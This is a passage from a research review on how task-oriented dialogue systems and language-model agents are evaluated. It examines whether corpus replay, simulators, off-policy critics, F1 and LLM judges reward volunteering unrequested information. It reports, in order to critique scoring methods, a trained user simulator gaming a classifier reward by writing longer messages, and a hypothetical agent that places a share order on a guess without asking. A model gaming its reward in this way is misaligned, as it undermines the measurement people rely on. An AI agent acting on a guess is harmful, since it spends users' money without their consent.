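Evidence suggests that simulated users would be too lenient on greedy systems. In one of Zhou and colleagues' tests, a simulator based on GPT-5-mini used 43% of its words in its first two messages, compared with 32% for people. *TRACER* (2026) reports the same tendency in customer-service conversations, where real users are brief and give information step by step. A greedy system takes a risk when it recommends a restaurant before it knows the price range. If the simulated user has already mentioned every constraint, that risk disappears, and the patient system's questions lose much of their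 value.

Simulated users also put up with things that real people reject. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compares simulated customers with real ones in 2,790 sales conversations whose outcomes were known. After a sales pitch, simulated customers kept considering the purchase 75% of the time, compared with 45% for real customers. A real customer may leave because of the product or the price. But a pitch is much more intrusive than an extra postcode, so a simulated user who stays after an unwelcome pitch is unlikely to leave because of a long list of contact details.

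Ratings from simulators have a similar problem. When Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.1 fill in the survey, it rated the agent's overall performance higher than people did, by 18% of the scale. The gap was 55% on whether the agent seemed human. Better simulators may reduce these gaps. *SimulatorArena* (2025) found closer agreement with human ratings of maths tutors and writing assistants when the simulator had a profile of the user it was imitating. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) found that its trained simulators agreed with people better than prompted ones did on *SimulatorArena*'s conversations. Neither result concerns unrequested information.

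Telling the simulator to behave more like a person is not enough. Zhou and colleagues prompted GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. The share of its words that came in the first two messages fell from 43% to 38%. But it expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people did, and its estimates of the agent's success became less accurate.

Training a simulator can reproduce the greedy bias on the user's side. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) rewarded a simulator for coverage, the share of the goal's details that it mentions. Like corpus success, coverage doesn't fall when details come too early, and they point out that a simulator can get a perfect score by putting every detail into its first message. They therefore added a reward for messages that a classifier mistakes for a real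 user's. With a fixed classifier, the simulator learnt within 75 training steps to get this reward by writing longer messages in fewer turns, so they retrained the classifier every 25 steps.

The resulting simulator, UserLM-2.0, covered 88% of the details on average. In 46.2% of its conversations, it covered at least 80% of them and also passed the tests for naturalness and basic quality, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator. Gul and colleagues tested how the simulator writes, but not whether it judges systems as people do.

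The experiment missing from the 2017 study, which would compare a patient and a greedy version of one system, could settle this too. People and a simulator would each talk to both versions and rate them, and researchers could then compare how the extra information affected each set of ratings. The human half would be affordable. In the 2022 trial, 400 conversations per system gave a margin of error of 0.12 on a five-point scale. With the same number per version, the new trial would have about an 80% chance of detecting a quarter-point difference between the two versions.

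## Can recorded dialogues be scored without the mismatch?

A recording shows how one user responded to one clerk. Estimating how a different system would have done with such users from recordings alone is a form of off-policy evaluation, which uses data produced by one policy to estimate how another would perform. The policy being tested is the target policy, and the one that produced the data is the behaviour policy. In MultiWOZ, the behaviour policy is whatever the clerks did.

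The classic method, importance weighting, leaves each recorded dialogue intact and changes how much it counts. Suppose that in 50 of 100 recordings the clerk opened by asking about the area, and 45 of those dialogues succeeded. In the other 50, the clerk named a restaurant at once, and 40 succeeded. A patient system would ask about the area 90% of the time, so the dialogues that open with the question count 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times each, and the others count 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 times. The estimated success rate is (45 × 1.8 + 40 × 0.2)/100 = 89%. There is no context mismatch, because every user who answers the question about the area heard it from a clerk.

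For N recorded dialogues τ with results R(τ), the estimate is

Ĵ = (1/N) Σ_τ R(τ) Π_t π_e(a_t | h_t) / π_b(a_t | h_t),

where π_e(a_t | h_t) is the probability that the target policy gives reply a_t after the history h_t, and π_b is the same for the behaviour policy. The user's probabilities appear in both policies' chances of producing the dialogue, so they cancel, and nobody has to model the user.

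### Why the weights fail for free text

The weights multiply from turn to turn. If the clerk and the patient system face the same choice seven times, a dialogue in which the clerk always took the patient option gets a weight of 1.8⁷, or about 61. About 8 in 1,000 recordings would be like this, and they would carry 48% of the total weight, so the estimate would depend heavily on a few conversations.

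Free text makes this far worse, because the system chooses among all possible sentences instead of two options. If a system gives each recorded word 80% of the probability that the clerks' policy gave it, the weight of a typical MultiWOZ dialogue, with seven replies of 14 words each, is 0.8⁹⁸, or about 3 in 10 billion. The probability that a clerk would type a particular sentence is also unknown.

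In *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) measured the weights for language models that shop on a website, play text games or answer questions. The weights spanned 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. The resulting estimates ranked the policies worse than chance, even though the researchers supplied the behaviour policy's exact probabilities. The average rank correlation between the estimates and the true results was −0.61.

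One remedy is to cap the weights, which the survey *Advances and Challenges in Conversational Recommender Systems* (2021) lists among the common techniques. A cap makes the estimate steadier but gives too little weight to the dialogues most like those the target policy would produce. Another remedy is to evaluate the choices made at each turn instead of the whole conversation. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) considers only which tool and which style a health coach chooses at each turn, and does not claim an unbiased estimate for whole conversations.

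*OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) compares replies by meaning instead of exact wording. Language models rate a new system's replies, and the method corrects those ratings using the errors the models made on older replies that people had rated. Older replies count for more if they are closer in meaning to the new ones. The method rates single replies, so it doesn't estimate how a conversation would continue. Liu and colleagues also warn that closeness in meaning can mislead, because two texts that differ only in a negation may look similar but have very different consequences. "Would you like the address?" and "Here is the address" could pose the same problem in a restaurant dialogue.

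### The offline critic

Lubis and colleagues avoid weights altogether. Their offline critic is a model that learns from recorded dialogues to estimate how likely a reply is to lead to success. It estimates a Q-value, Q(s, a), which is the expected final reward if the system gives reply a in state s and then continues with its own policy. They train a separate critic for each system under test:

1. Draw a recorded dialogue. At each turn, a recurrent network combines the user's words with the dialogue state and carries information over from earlier turns. The result is the state s_t.
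2. Add the reply a_t, either as words or as the hidden code from which a system such as LAVA writes its sentence.
3. Add the user's goal. The system under test never sees it, but the critic can use it because it only scores replies.
4. Set the reward r_t to 0 for every turn except the last, where it is 1 if the recorded dialogue succeeded and 0 if it failed.
5. Adjust the critic so that its estimate for the recorded reply moves towards the Bellman target,

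   y_t = r_t + γ Q(s_{t+1}, a′_{t+1}),

   where a′_{t+1} is the reply that the tested system gives at the next recorded turn, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. At the last turn, the target is simply the reward.
6. To make an estimate, run the critic several times with different parts of the network randomly switched off, a technique called dropout, and keep the lowest result.

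The system's score is the average of the critic's estimates for the system's first replies in the test dialogues. The critic is pessimistic because it takes the lowest of several estimates for each reply. These estimates vary most for replies unlike those in the training data, so taking the lowest reduces the scores of those replies the most.

The critic receives a history containing the recorded clerk's earlier replies, rather than the pseudo-dialogue used for corpus success. Only the reply it is scoring comes from the system, so the user's latest turn always fits what came before it.

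This helps the patient system in the Italian restaurant example, because its question about the area no longer counts as a missed chance to give the address. The critic can estimate the question's value from what happened in recordings where clerks asked similar ones. At the next turn, the recorded clerk has already named a restaurant and given the address, so the system only has to supply the phone number.

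But the recording doesn't show how the user would have reacted to the tested system's reply. In step 5, the next state s_{t+1} always follows the clerk's reply, so the critic has to estimate the value of a different reply from recorded replies that resemble it. As in replay with the recorded history, the system also never has to cope with its own earlier mistakes. *CONFETTI* (2025), a test of how models call software functions in conversation, notes that supplying a correct history can inflate scores on later turns, because the model can copy the pattern of the earlier replies.

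The critic also needs examples of failed dialogues, because only these can show which replies lead to failure. Lubis and colleagues suggest that one can assume full reward for every dialogue if a corpus shows desirable behaviour. But without a discount, a critic that gave every reply a value of 1 would then satisfy the Bellman equation for any system, good or bad. With a discount, a critic could satisfy the equation using only the number of turns left. In their own experiments, Lubis and colleagues used MultiWOZ's labels of success and failure.

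### The hotel dialogue, turn by turn

Lubis and colleagues illustrate the difference with the hotel dialogue in which LAVA receives full marks for corpus success. They list the critic's estimate for each of LAVA's replies.

| Recorded user | LAVA's reply | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for a place to stay | Hotel's name, address, postcode, phone | 0.4730 |
| Asks about the star rating | Name, area, phone, postcode | 0.4569 |
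| Asks for a certain price range | Name, address, postcode, phone | 0.4478 |
| Asks for a hotel and a booking | Announces a booking | 0.4461 |
| Accepts the clerk's suggestion, wants the reference number | Reference number | 0.4205 |
| Asks for a restaurant nearby | Name, address, postcode, phone | 0.4167 |
| Asks for a table | Announces a booking, gives the reference number | 0.4095 |
| Final turn | Goodbye | 0.4161 |

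They attribute the falling estimates to the replies that don't fit. The individual values only partly support this. The highest estimate goes to the first reply, which is also one of the greediest. The largest drop, 0.0256, comes at the fifth turn, where LAVA gives the reference number to a user who has just asked for it. This reply fits the recorded history that the critic receives.

The last estimate, 0.42, is also odd. The recorded clerk and LAVA both wish the user a great day, and nothing can go wrong after that. If the recording has a success label, a well-calibrated critic should give a value close to 1. The deliberate pessimism may explain part of the difference. The example doesn't include estimates for the clerk's own replies, which would have shown whether the decline comes from LAVA or from the dialogue.

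### Agreement with people

Across the four systems in the 2022 user trial, the critic's scores correlate with human-rated success at 0.755, compared with −0.46 for corpus success. The table shows the critic's estimates multiplied by 100.

| System | Critic | Corpus success | Human-rated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| AuGPT | 52.45 ± 0.02 | 67.2% | 90.75% |
| LAVA+PLAS | 51.76 ± 0.03 | 73.4% | 63.0% |
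| HDSA | 49.00 ± 0.09 | 74.5% | 55.25% |
| LAVA | 48.95 ± 0.08 | 94.8% | 63.25% |
| Human clerks | 52.68 ± 0.02 | 82.3% | not tested |

The critic correctly ranks AuGPT first, and corpus success does not. But with only four systems, chance would produce a correlation at least as far from zero as 0.755 about a quarter of the time. Without AuGPT, the critic's correlation falls to 0.46 and that of corpus success rises to 0.48, so the critic is no better a guide to the other three systems than corpus success, the score it is meant to replace.

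It also gets two of the three pairs among them wrong. HDSA and LAVA receive practically the same score, although the success rate people reported was 8 points higher for LAVA. LAVA+PLAS scores 2.8 points above LAVA, a gap equal to three quarters of the range in the table, although people found the two equally successful. LAVA+PLAS learnt from a critic of the same kind, so its lead may repeat the problem LAVA had with corpus success.

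All the critic's scores lie between 49 and 53, while human-rated success ranges from 55% to 91%, so the critic's scores are useful at most for ranking systems. Lubis and colleagues conclude from the narrow margins of error that most of the differences are statistically significant. However, each score comes from a separately trained network. An average over many test dialogues can be precise even if retraining the network would shift it by a point, which would be enough to reorder some systems.

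Another result favours the critic. HDSA normally predicts which action to take, such as giving an address, before it writes a sentence. When Lubis and colleagues supplied the correct actions instead, HDSA's critic score rose from 49.00 to 49.89. A good measure should show this improvement, but so should one that only measures resemblance to the clerks, since the correct actions are the clerks' own. The critic doesn't simply measure similar wording, though, because HDSA has the highest BLEU score of the four systems and almost the lowest critic score.

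### Training on the critic's estimates

Lubis and colleagues built LAVA+PLAS to see whether the critic could also improve a system. They started from a version of LAVA that had not learnt from corpus success, and trained the critic and the policy in alternation. The policy learnt to choose hidden codes with high estimates, with a penalty for codes far from the one that represents the clerk's reply. These are averages over five training runs:

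| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Inform rate | 66.1% | 83.9% |
| Corpus success | 52.0% | 67.5% |
| Success with simulated users | 31.9% | 39.4% |
| Bookings completed with simulated users | 19.1% | 36.7% |
| BLEU | 0.17 | 0.14 |

Lubis and colleagues stress that they did not train the policy on any of these measures. But they used corpus success to choose which checkpoint, or saved version, to keep from each run, which would tend to raise that score. The 7.5-point gain with simulated users is better evidence because they did not use the simulator for training or selection.

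BLEU fell less than it had when LAVA learnt from corpus success. Lubis and colleagues attribute the smaller drop to a reward that does not encourage out-of-context replies. The penalty for moving away from the clerk's reply could also have limited the drop.

The user trial used the best of the five runs, which tied with LAVA. Training on the critic therefore gave users no measurable benefit over training on corpus success.

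### Replies that the clerks never gave

The critic can score a greedy reply reliably only if the corpus contains a similar reply in a similar situation, followed by the user's reaction. Some MultiWOZ clerks volunteered a list of contact details, as in the Queens' College dialogue. Few would have repeated the list when asked about the star rating, and if the corpus has no recordings of this, the critic's score is a guess.

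*Grounded in Reality* (2025) describes how these guesses can go wrong. The possible histories and replies are practically endless, so the model must assign values to many replies that are not in the data. Some of these values will be too high, and each Bellman update passes the errors on to earlier turns. A policy that chooses replies with high values will also choose replies whose values are overestimated.

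Pessimism makes the critic less likely to overrate a strange reply, but biases it towards familiar ones. A greedy system loses points for volunteering details if clerks rarely did, even if users would have welcomed them, and a patient system can lose points for an unusual but sensible question. We therefore can't tell from the critic's score whether a reply is bad or just rare.

In *On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation*, Sodhi, Wu and colleagues (2023) make this bias the training objective. They trained systems on MultiWOZ and two other collections, with a reward of 1 if the reply was close enough in meaning to the recorded one and 0 otherwise. They designed this reward for software that suggests replies to a human agent, for which imitation is a reasonable aim. Used as a measure of success, it would give 0 to any good reply whose meaning was not close enough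 to the recorded one.

### Learning from conversations with other systems

Jiang, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Automatic Evaluation of Dialog Systems*, argued against using dialogues between people to evaluate dialogue systems. The human agents in their flight-booking corpus almost always booked the right ticket, whereas dialogue systems fail in many ways. No method can accurately estimate how a system performs in situations that the recorded dialogues hardly cover.

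Their own method, ENIGMA, uses conversations between people and other dialogue systems, each with a rating. A network based on RoBERTa, a pre-trained language model, estimates for each point in a conversation the ratio

ζ(s, a) = d_π(s, a) / d_D(s, a),

where d_π is how often the tested system would reach that point and d_D is how often the data contain it. The score is the weighted average of the ratings, Σ ζr / Σ ζ. This has the same purpose as importance weighting, but the network learns the ratio directly from the text, so nobody has to know the other systems' probabilities or multiply them over a whole dialogue.

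To test ENIGMA, Jiang and colleagues had 20 people hold five conversations each with 24 flight-booking systems. They estimated each system's score from conversations with the other 23 and compared it with the ratings the system had received. They did the same with 29 chat systems. For comparison, they used self-play, in which a program takes the user's part. The table gives average correlations with human scores.

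| Test | ENIGMA | Self-play | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight booking, all systems | 0.96 | 0.73 | −0.04 |
| Flight booking, better systems only | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Chat | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Chat, without data from similar systems | 0.65 | 0.36 | |

These results are based on far more systems than the critic's. But the flight-booking systems were very similar, because Jiang and colleagues had trained them on different portions of one corpus with different settings. Without data from similar systems, the correlation for chat falls from 0.97 to 0.65 (last row). To test a new kind of system, a developer would first need people to talk to several systems like it and rate them.

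ENIGMA could in principle score a greedy policy fairly, because its data contain real users' reactions to what systems said. If the data included both greedy and patient systems, the ratings would reflect any annoyance or convenience users experienced. Jiang and colleagues did not test this.

They also tried a method that, like the critic, fits only a Q-function. Its estimates stayed at 0 for the two systems they examined, which they attributed to rewards arriving only at the end of a conversation. The critic learns from the same kind of sparse reward. Liu and colleagues had little more success with a related method in 2026. Its rank correlation with true results averaged 0.10, although most of their tests only required ranking five versions of one agent that took random actions 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the time. Their own method, which averaged 0.82, learns to predict how the environment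 responds and lets the agent act in that simulation. It is therefore closer to a user simulator than to a critic, and none of its tests involved a conversation with a user.

Google researchers compared a ratio method with human ratings before they deployed a chatbot that talks about animals. *Dynamic Planning in Open-Ended Dialogue using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists both figures for nine policies. The correlation between the two is 0.57, with a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 0.9, and the researchers consider off-policy evaluation less reliable than letting people talk to the system. Ratings from paid evaluators did not reliably predict users' responses either. The policy they rated lowest held 30% longer conversations with Google Assistant users than the existing system did, and drew 32% more thanks and praise. The policy they rated highest drew 27% more negative feedback.

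### Turning the recording into a user who reacts

Another approach keeps what the recorded user wanted but drops the fixed turns. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) applies it to recorded sessions between developers and coding agents, which are programs that write and change software. Language models extract what the user wanted, what would satisfy each request, and what led the user to make it. A simulated user then makes a request only when the conditions that led to it hold. In the restaurant example, the simulated user would ask for a phone number only after the system had named a restaurant.

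Kim and colleagues checked whether the simulated user reacts sensibly to a changed agent. They replayed 89 sessions with two agents, one that repeated the actions the real user had objected to and one that avoided them. The second agent won in 52 sessions, lost in 23 and tied in 14. With an older simulator that chose its replies from a script of the recorded messages, the second agent's advantage was too small to distinguish from chance. When an agent did something that wasn't in the recording, the older simulator usually had no fitting message, so it just accepted the work or told the agent to continue.

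The new simulator also has faults. In 52% of replays, it asked for work that the real user never requested. A recording can't supply preferences that the user never expressed, so if a system asks about the area and the original clerk did not, the simulator must invent an answer or say it has no preference.

The score in these comparisons multiplies the share of goals met by (n_real + 1)/(n_sim + 1), where n_real and n_sim are the numbers of messages the real and simulated users sent after the first request. In the Italian restaurant example, leaving out goodbyes, the greedy system would get 2/1 = 2 because the user needs no further message. The patient system would get 2/3 because the user has to answer the question about the area and then ask for the address and phone number. The formula counts the messages a user has to write, but not the unrequested details the user has to read.

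## When is unrequested information a fault, and can a score charge for it?

A detail that the user didn't ask for takes effort to read, but it may save a question. Let p be the probability that the user wants the detail, a the effort of taking it in, and q the effort of asking for it. If the system volunteers the detail, every user spends a. If it waits, only the users who want the detail spend anything, and they spend q + a. On average, volunteering takes less effort when a < p(q + a), which means

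p > a / (q + a).

Suppose that reading a phone number takes one second, while typing a request and waiting for the answer takes ten. Volunteering the number then saves time on average if more than one user in 11, or about 9%, wants it. In a spoken conversation, hearing the number might take five seconds and asking for it another five, which raises the threshold to 50%. These times are invented, but unrequested information is a greater burden in speech, because a listener can't skip a line as a reader can and has to sit through the whole list and remember the part that matters.

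The probability that the information is useful also depends on when the system gives it. If 60% of users want the phone number of the restaurant they choose, but only 40% accept the first suggestion, a number given with that suggestion is useful about 24% of the time. That is enough to justify including the number in the typed conversation but not in the spoken one.

Under the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, speakers should give as much information as the conversation requires, and no more. Grice had doubts about the second half, since too much information might just waste time. But he also thought the excess could confuse listeners or make them look for a point that isn't there. A user who asks whether a hotel has parking and gets its phone number as well may conclude that they have to call to reserve a space.

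### Do users prefer shorter conversations?

The 2022 trial seems to favor systems that use fewer turns. Lubis and colleagues found a correlation of −0.97 between the average length of a system's simulated conversations and its human-rated success. They conclude that people think better of a system that needs fewer turns.

| System | Turns, simulated | Conversations completed, simulated | Human-rated success |
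|---|---|---|---|
| AuGPT | 14.5 | 89.2% | 90.75% |
| LAVA+PLAS | 23.5 | 54.2% | 63.0% |
| LAVA | 26.6 | 49.2% | 63.25% |
| HDSA | 31.3 | 36.7% | 55.25% |

But conversations also get longer when the system fails and the simulated user keeps trying. The systems in the table that completed fewer conversations also took more turns. Volunteering information doesn't explain the order, because LAVA, whose printed replies are the greediest, needed about three more turns than LAVA+PLAS. The correlation is therefore weak evidence about whether people like to get a phone number early.

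The judges in the 2017 trial did not mark down the greedy system, but nobody asked them about unneeded details. Judges can reach a different verdict when asked about efficiency rather than success. In *Multi-Agent Task-Oriented Dialog Policy Learning with Role-Aware Reward Decomposition*, paid workers compared 100 pairs of conversations between a system and a simulated user. In each pair, one conversation came from programs trained with the paper's joint method and the other from programs trained separately. The joint method won on task success 70 times and lost 11 times. On whether the system gave the required information efficiently, it won only 49 times and lost 28. Its conversations were about one turn longer in automatic tests, which may have counted against it. The workers only read the conversations, and the experiment did not vary how much unrequested information the systems gave.

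### Weights from user ratings

Instead of guessing how much a long conversation bothers people, developers can estimate it from ratings. Walker, Litman and colleagues (1997), in *PARADISE*, proposed such a method for spoken dialogue systems. It subtracts the costs of a conversation from its success:

Performance = α N(κ) − Σ_i w_i N(c_i).

Here κ measures task success, each c_i is a cost such as the number of utterances, and α and w_i are weights. Evaluators calculate κ by comparing the values that the system and user exchanged, such as the departure city, with the correct values for the task. The formula is κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E)), where P(A) is the share of values that agree and P(E) is the share expected to agree by chance. The function N puts utterances, seconds and κ on a common scale by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation.

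To fit the weights, developers have people talk to several systems and rate their satisfaction. A linear regression then finds the weights that best predict the ratings from κ and the costs. Developers remove the factors that don't contribute significantly and refit the rest. They can then estimate satisfaction without collecting new ratings.

Walker and colleagues illustrate this with invented data on 16 users of two train information systems. System A confirms every detail explicitly, while system B confirms details in passing as it asks the next question.

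| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Average κ | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Utterances | 49.5 | 27.8 |
| Utterances spent on repairs | 27 | 10.1 |
| User satisfaction | 2 | 3.5 |
| Performance | −0.44 | 0.44 |

The fitted formula is 0.40 N(κ) − 0.78 N(repairs). It omits the total number of utterances, which has a correlation of 0.91 with the number of repairs and so adds almost no information. System B scores higher although it is less successful, but with so few users the difference falls just short of statistical significance.

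A developer could add the number of unrequested details to the score as another penalty, weighted by a regression on users' ratings. The weight would be close to zero if users didn't mind the details, and the penalty would become a bonus if they welcomed them. One greedy and one patient system wouldn't be enough for this, because the greedy one would have both shorter conversations and more unrequested details, and the regression couldn't separate their effects on the ratings. Adding a system that gives information only when users ask, but then lists everything it has, would help to separate them.

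Walker and colleagues warn that the weights may not apply to other systems. According to *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019), researchers tested the method on systems for reading email, voice dialling and looking up trains. It could predict ratings but not distinguish between groups of users. That is a drawback here, because a tourist may welcome an address that a local doesn't need.

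Walker and colleagues also admit that κ gives no credit for useful information that the user did not request, or for suggesting an express train instead of a local one. The 2021 review *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* reports that researchers now use PARADISE much less, mostly as a reference point for newer methods.

### Precision and F1

Inform precision is the share of the given slots that the user needed, so it penalizes excess information. Computing it doesn't require asking users how much they mind the excess. Suppose a user wants a restaurant's address and phone number, and the system also gives the postcode, area, price range and type of food. Recall is 2/2 = 1.0, precision is 2/6 = 0.33, and F1 is 2 × 0.33 × 1.0 / (0.33 + 1.0) = 0.5.

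| Slots given | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address and phone number | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| The same two and four others | 1.0 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| Address only | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.67 |

F1 ranks the system that leaves out the phone number above the one that gives too much information. Most people who need to ring the restaurant would disagree. F2, a variant that gives recall more weight, reverses the order, scoring the system that gives six slots 0.71 and the one that gives only the address 0.56. But the ranking then depends on how much weight the developer chooses to give recall.

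We can compare this charge with the effort threshold above. Over many conversations, let C be the number of needed slots that the system gave, G the number it gave altogether, and K the number that users needed. Then

F1 = 2C / (G + K).

An extra detail that users need with probability p adds an average of 2p to the numerator of F1 and 1 to the denominator, so it raises F1 only if p > F1/2. For a system with an F1 of 0.8, the threshold is 40%. That is close to the 50% in the spoken example but more than four times the 9% in the typed one, so F1 would penalize details that save time for users who type. The threshold also rises as the system improves, although an extra postcode is no harder to read.

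Whether precision penalises a system for giving information early depends on where the list of requested slots comes from. If it comes from the user's goal, an address that the goal includes counts as correct even if the system gives it before the user asks. The score still penalises details that the user never needed.

We can't tell from the 2022 trial whether penalizing unrequested information makes a score more accurate. In simulation, F1, which penalizes it, ranged from 81 out of 100 for AuGPT to 50 for HDSA and had a correlation of 0.99 with human-rated success. Simulated success, which ignores unrequested information, correlated equally well with the human ratings.

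### Why charging for length can make a system greedier

Suppose a patient system names a restaurant, the user asks for the address and phone number together, the system gives both, and they say goodbye. That takes three exchanges. A greedy system gives the name and all six details at once, so the user says goodbye in the second exchange. The table shows their scores if success adds one point, each exchange subtracts w and each unrequested detail subtracts v.

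| Score | Patient | Greedy |
|---|---|---|
| Success only | 1 | 1 |
| Success minus length | 1 − 3w | 1 − 2w |
| Success minus excess | 1 | 1 − 4v |
| Success minus both | 1 − 3w | 1 − 2w − 4v |

Any penalty on the number of exchanges alone puts the greedy system ahead, even though this user can react. If the score also penalizes unneeded details, the patient system wins only if 4v > w, that is, if four unneeded details are worse than one more exchange. Penalizing words instead of exchanges would discourage long lists, but it would also discourage polite or clear sentences.

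This matters for training because dialogue systems that use reinforcement learning mainly optimise success and the number of turns, according to *How to Evaluate Your Dialogue Models* (2021). In *Multi-Agent Task-Oriented Dialog Policy Learning with Role-Aware Reward Decomposition*, a system earns 20 points for success, loses one point for every turn, and loses another if it doesn't answer a request immediately. It loses no points for giving unneeded details.

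With a rule-based simulated user, this training raised success from 84.2% to 87.7%, while inform F1 fell from 83.3 to 79.9. The system may have learnt to volunteer more information, or it may have left out more of what the user wanted. The paper doesn't list precision and recall separately, so we can't tell. The average dialogue length hardly changed, from 7.76 to 7.63 turns. Reinforcement learning doesn't have to lower F1, since another system, trained directly with the same simulated user, reached 92.1.

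### Language models as judges

A language model can read the conversation instead of counting slots, and could in principle notice that a detail was useful in one context and distracting in another. Acikgoz, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *TD-EVAL*, use GPT-4o in this way. For every reply, the judge sees the conversation so far and the database results, and gives three ratings from 1 to 5:

- Conversation cohesion: whether the reply is relevant to the user's request and follows from the conversation.
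- Backend knowledge consistency: whether it agrees with the database.
- Policy compliance: whether the system asks for necessary details and avoids suggesting or booking something too early.

The judge also compares whole conversations in pairs, and the results determine a ranking of the systems.

In one example, a user wants an expensive Caribbean restaurant in the centre. The database has none, but the system replies that it has found one. The conversation still gets full marks for Inform and success, while the judge gives the false reply an average score of 1.33.

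The judge's instructions penalise some greedy behaviour. When many venues match, the system should say how many there are and ask for further constraints, so naming one of 33 restaurants straight away would lose points. A reply that gives a hotel's phone number when the user asked about its star rating should score badly on cohesion. But the instructions include no deduction for a correct, unrequested postcode. They also reflect the developers' idea of good service, and a user who is happy with any of the 33 restaurants might prefer an immediate suggestion.

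Acikgoz and colleagues checked the ratings by having nine people with a background in computer science rate 90 conversations with simulated users. They used Gwet's AC1 to measure agreement, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Conversations | TD-EVAL | Traditional score |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| MultiWOZ | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| τ-bench | 0.47 | 0.43 |

The human raters' agreement with each other was 0.56 on a separate set of conversations, so the judge agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. The traditional scores were at a disadvantage because they only distinguish success from failure, while people used a five-point scale. The raters worked from nearly the same instructions as the judge, so the agreement between them shows that the model can apply those instructions, but not that users would want the system to follow them.

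The comparison of whole conversations is harder to interpret. Among the seven systems in the published ranking, Llama-3.1-405B came second on ratings of single replies but fifth on whole conversations, while GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini rose from fourth and fifth to second and third. GPT-4o was the judge and may have favoured a style like its own, but it may instead have preferred how these systems handled the whole task. The paper's text also gives different scores from its table and puts Mistral-Large second, where the table puts it fourth.

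Other automatic scores treat length in opposite ways. *Unstructured Text Enhanced Open-domain Dialogue System* (2024), a survey of systems for general conversation, notes that researchers often report average reply length and usually take more words to mean more information. *Measuring Semantic Progress in Multi-turn Dialogue via Information Gain* (2026) measures how far a conversation reduces uncertainty about a question, and gives less and less credit for redundant information. Such a score should discourage a system from repeating contact details at every turn. But an unneeded postcode isn't a repetition, so any penalty for it would depend on how well the score detects irrelevance to the question.

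Language-model judges can also favour longer answers when the extra text adds little. Acikgoz and colleagues found that GPT-4o's ratings were stable over five runs, and that two other models ranked three systems in the same order. These results don't rule out a bias towards length, because all the judges could share it. In one example, a user of an online shop asks only how many T-shirt options there are. The assistant gives the wrong number and lists ten shirts with their colour, size, material and style. The judge rates the reply 4 out of 5 for cohesion and criticises the number but not the list. Researchers could test for a length bias by adding correct but unrequested details to some replies, then comparing how the judge's ratings and live users' ratings change.

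## Do tests of language-model agents have the same weakness?

Language-model agents talk to users and call tools, which are functions in other software that look up a flight, place an order or change a file. A test can therefore check what an agent did as well as what it wrote. Some current tests still fix the user's messages in advance, so an agent can fail by asking a sensible question, just as a patient system can in corpus replay. The best-known tests of customer-service agents use a simulated user who can answer, and they fail an agent that makes a wrong booking. But when they check the agent's replies, they look only for required items, so extra information still doesn't lower the score.

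### A scripted user who never answers

The benchmark in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* tests how well models call tools, and also whether they can refrain from a call. Its multi-turn part has 800 dialogues in four categories, which are variations on the same scenarios. Each dialogue has a fixed series of user messages and a reference list of the calls that the agent should make at each turn. As Liu and Han (2026), in *Asking Earns Nothing*, explain, a dialogue passes only if the agent meets these conditions at every turn for which the reference lists a call:

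1. The agent makes at least one call.
2. The simulated files, orders and other records are in the same state as after the reference calls.
3. Everything that the reference calls returned is among the results that the agent has obtained so far.

The third condition resembles the MultiWOZ rule that the mentioned slots must include the required ones, so extra lookups do no harm. The second condition is much stricter, because a dialogue fails if the agent places an order that the reference doesn't contain. An agent also fails if it finishes a task one turn earlier than scripted. So BFCL, unlike corpus success, doesn't reward agents for getting ahead of the user.

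The first condition penalises questions. In two of the four categories, the agent lacks a tool or a value from the user's message that it needs at one turn. BFCL's task definition says the agent should then ask for what is missing. But the reference lists no calls for that turn, so the scoring script skips that turn.

In one such dialogue, the user wants to buy shares but doesn't say in which company. A cautious agent asks, while a reckless one guesses and places an order. Neither choice affects the score at that turn. The script supplies the missing name at the next turn, whether or not the agent asked. If the cautious agent then asks to confirm the company before spending the money, it gets no answer, and the dialogue fails because the turn has no call. The reckless agent's guess counts against it only if a wrong order is still in the records at a later check.

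Under this rule, even occasional questions can lower an agent's pass rate substantially. An agent that makes no mistakes but asks for confirmation before one action in ten would pass a four-action dialogue only 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% of the time. It would always pass if the user could reply "yes, go ahead".

Liu and Han also found a way to score the skipped turn. Each dialogue with something missing has a twin in which the same request is complete. They selected 223 pairs in which the requested action changes something, such as placing an order, and calculated

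decision accuracy = ½ (share of complete requests on which the agent tries to act + share of incomplete requests on which it does not).

An agent that always acts scores 50%, and so does one that never acts.

| Model | BFCL score, incomplete versions | Acts when complete | Holds back when incomplete | Decision accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 32.7% | 83.4% | 78.0% | 80.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.7% | 97.8% | 59.2% | 78.5% |
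| Qwen3.8-Max | 47.1% | 89.7% | 66.8% | 78.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 52.5% | 91.5% | 63.2% | 77.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58.7% | 97.8% | 56.5% | 77.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 52.0% | 92.4% | 59.2% | 75.8% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 22.9% | 83.4% | 52.0% | 67.7% |

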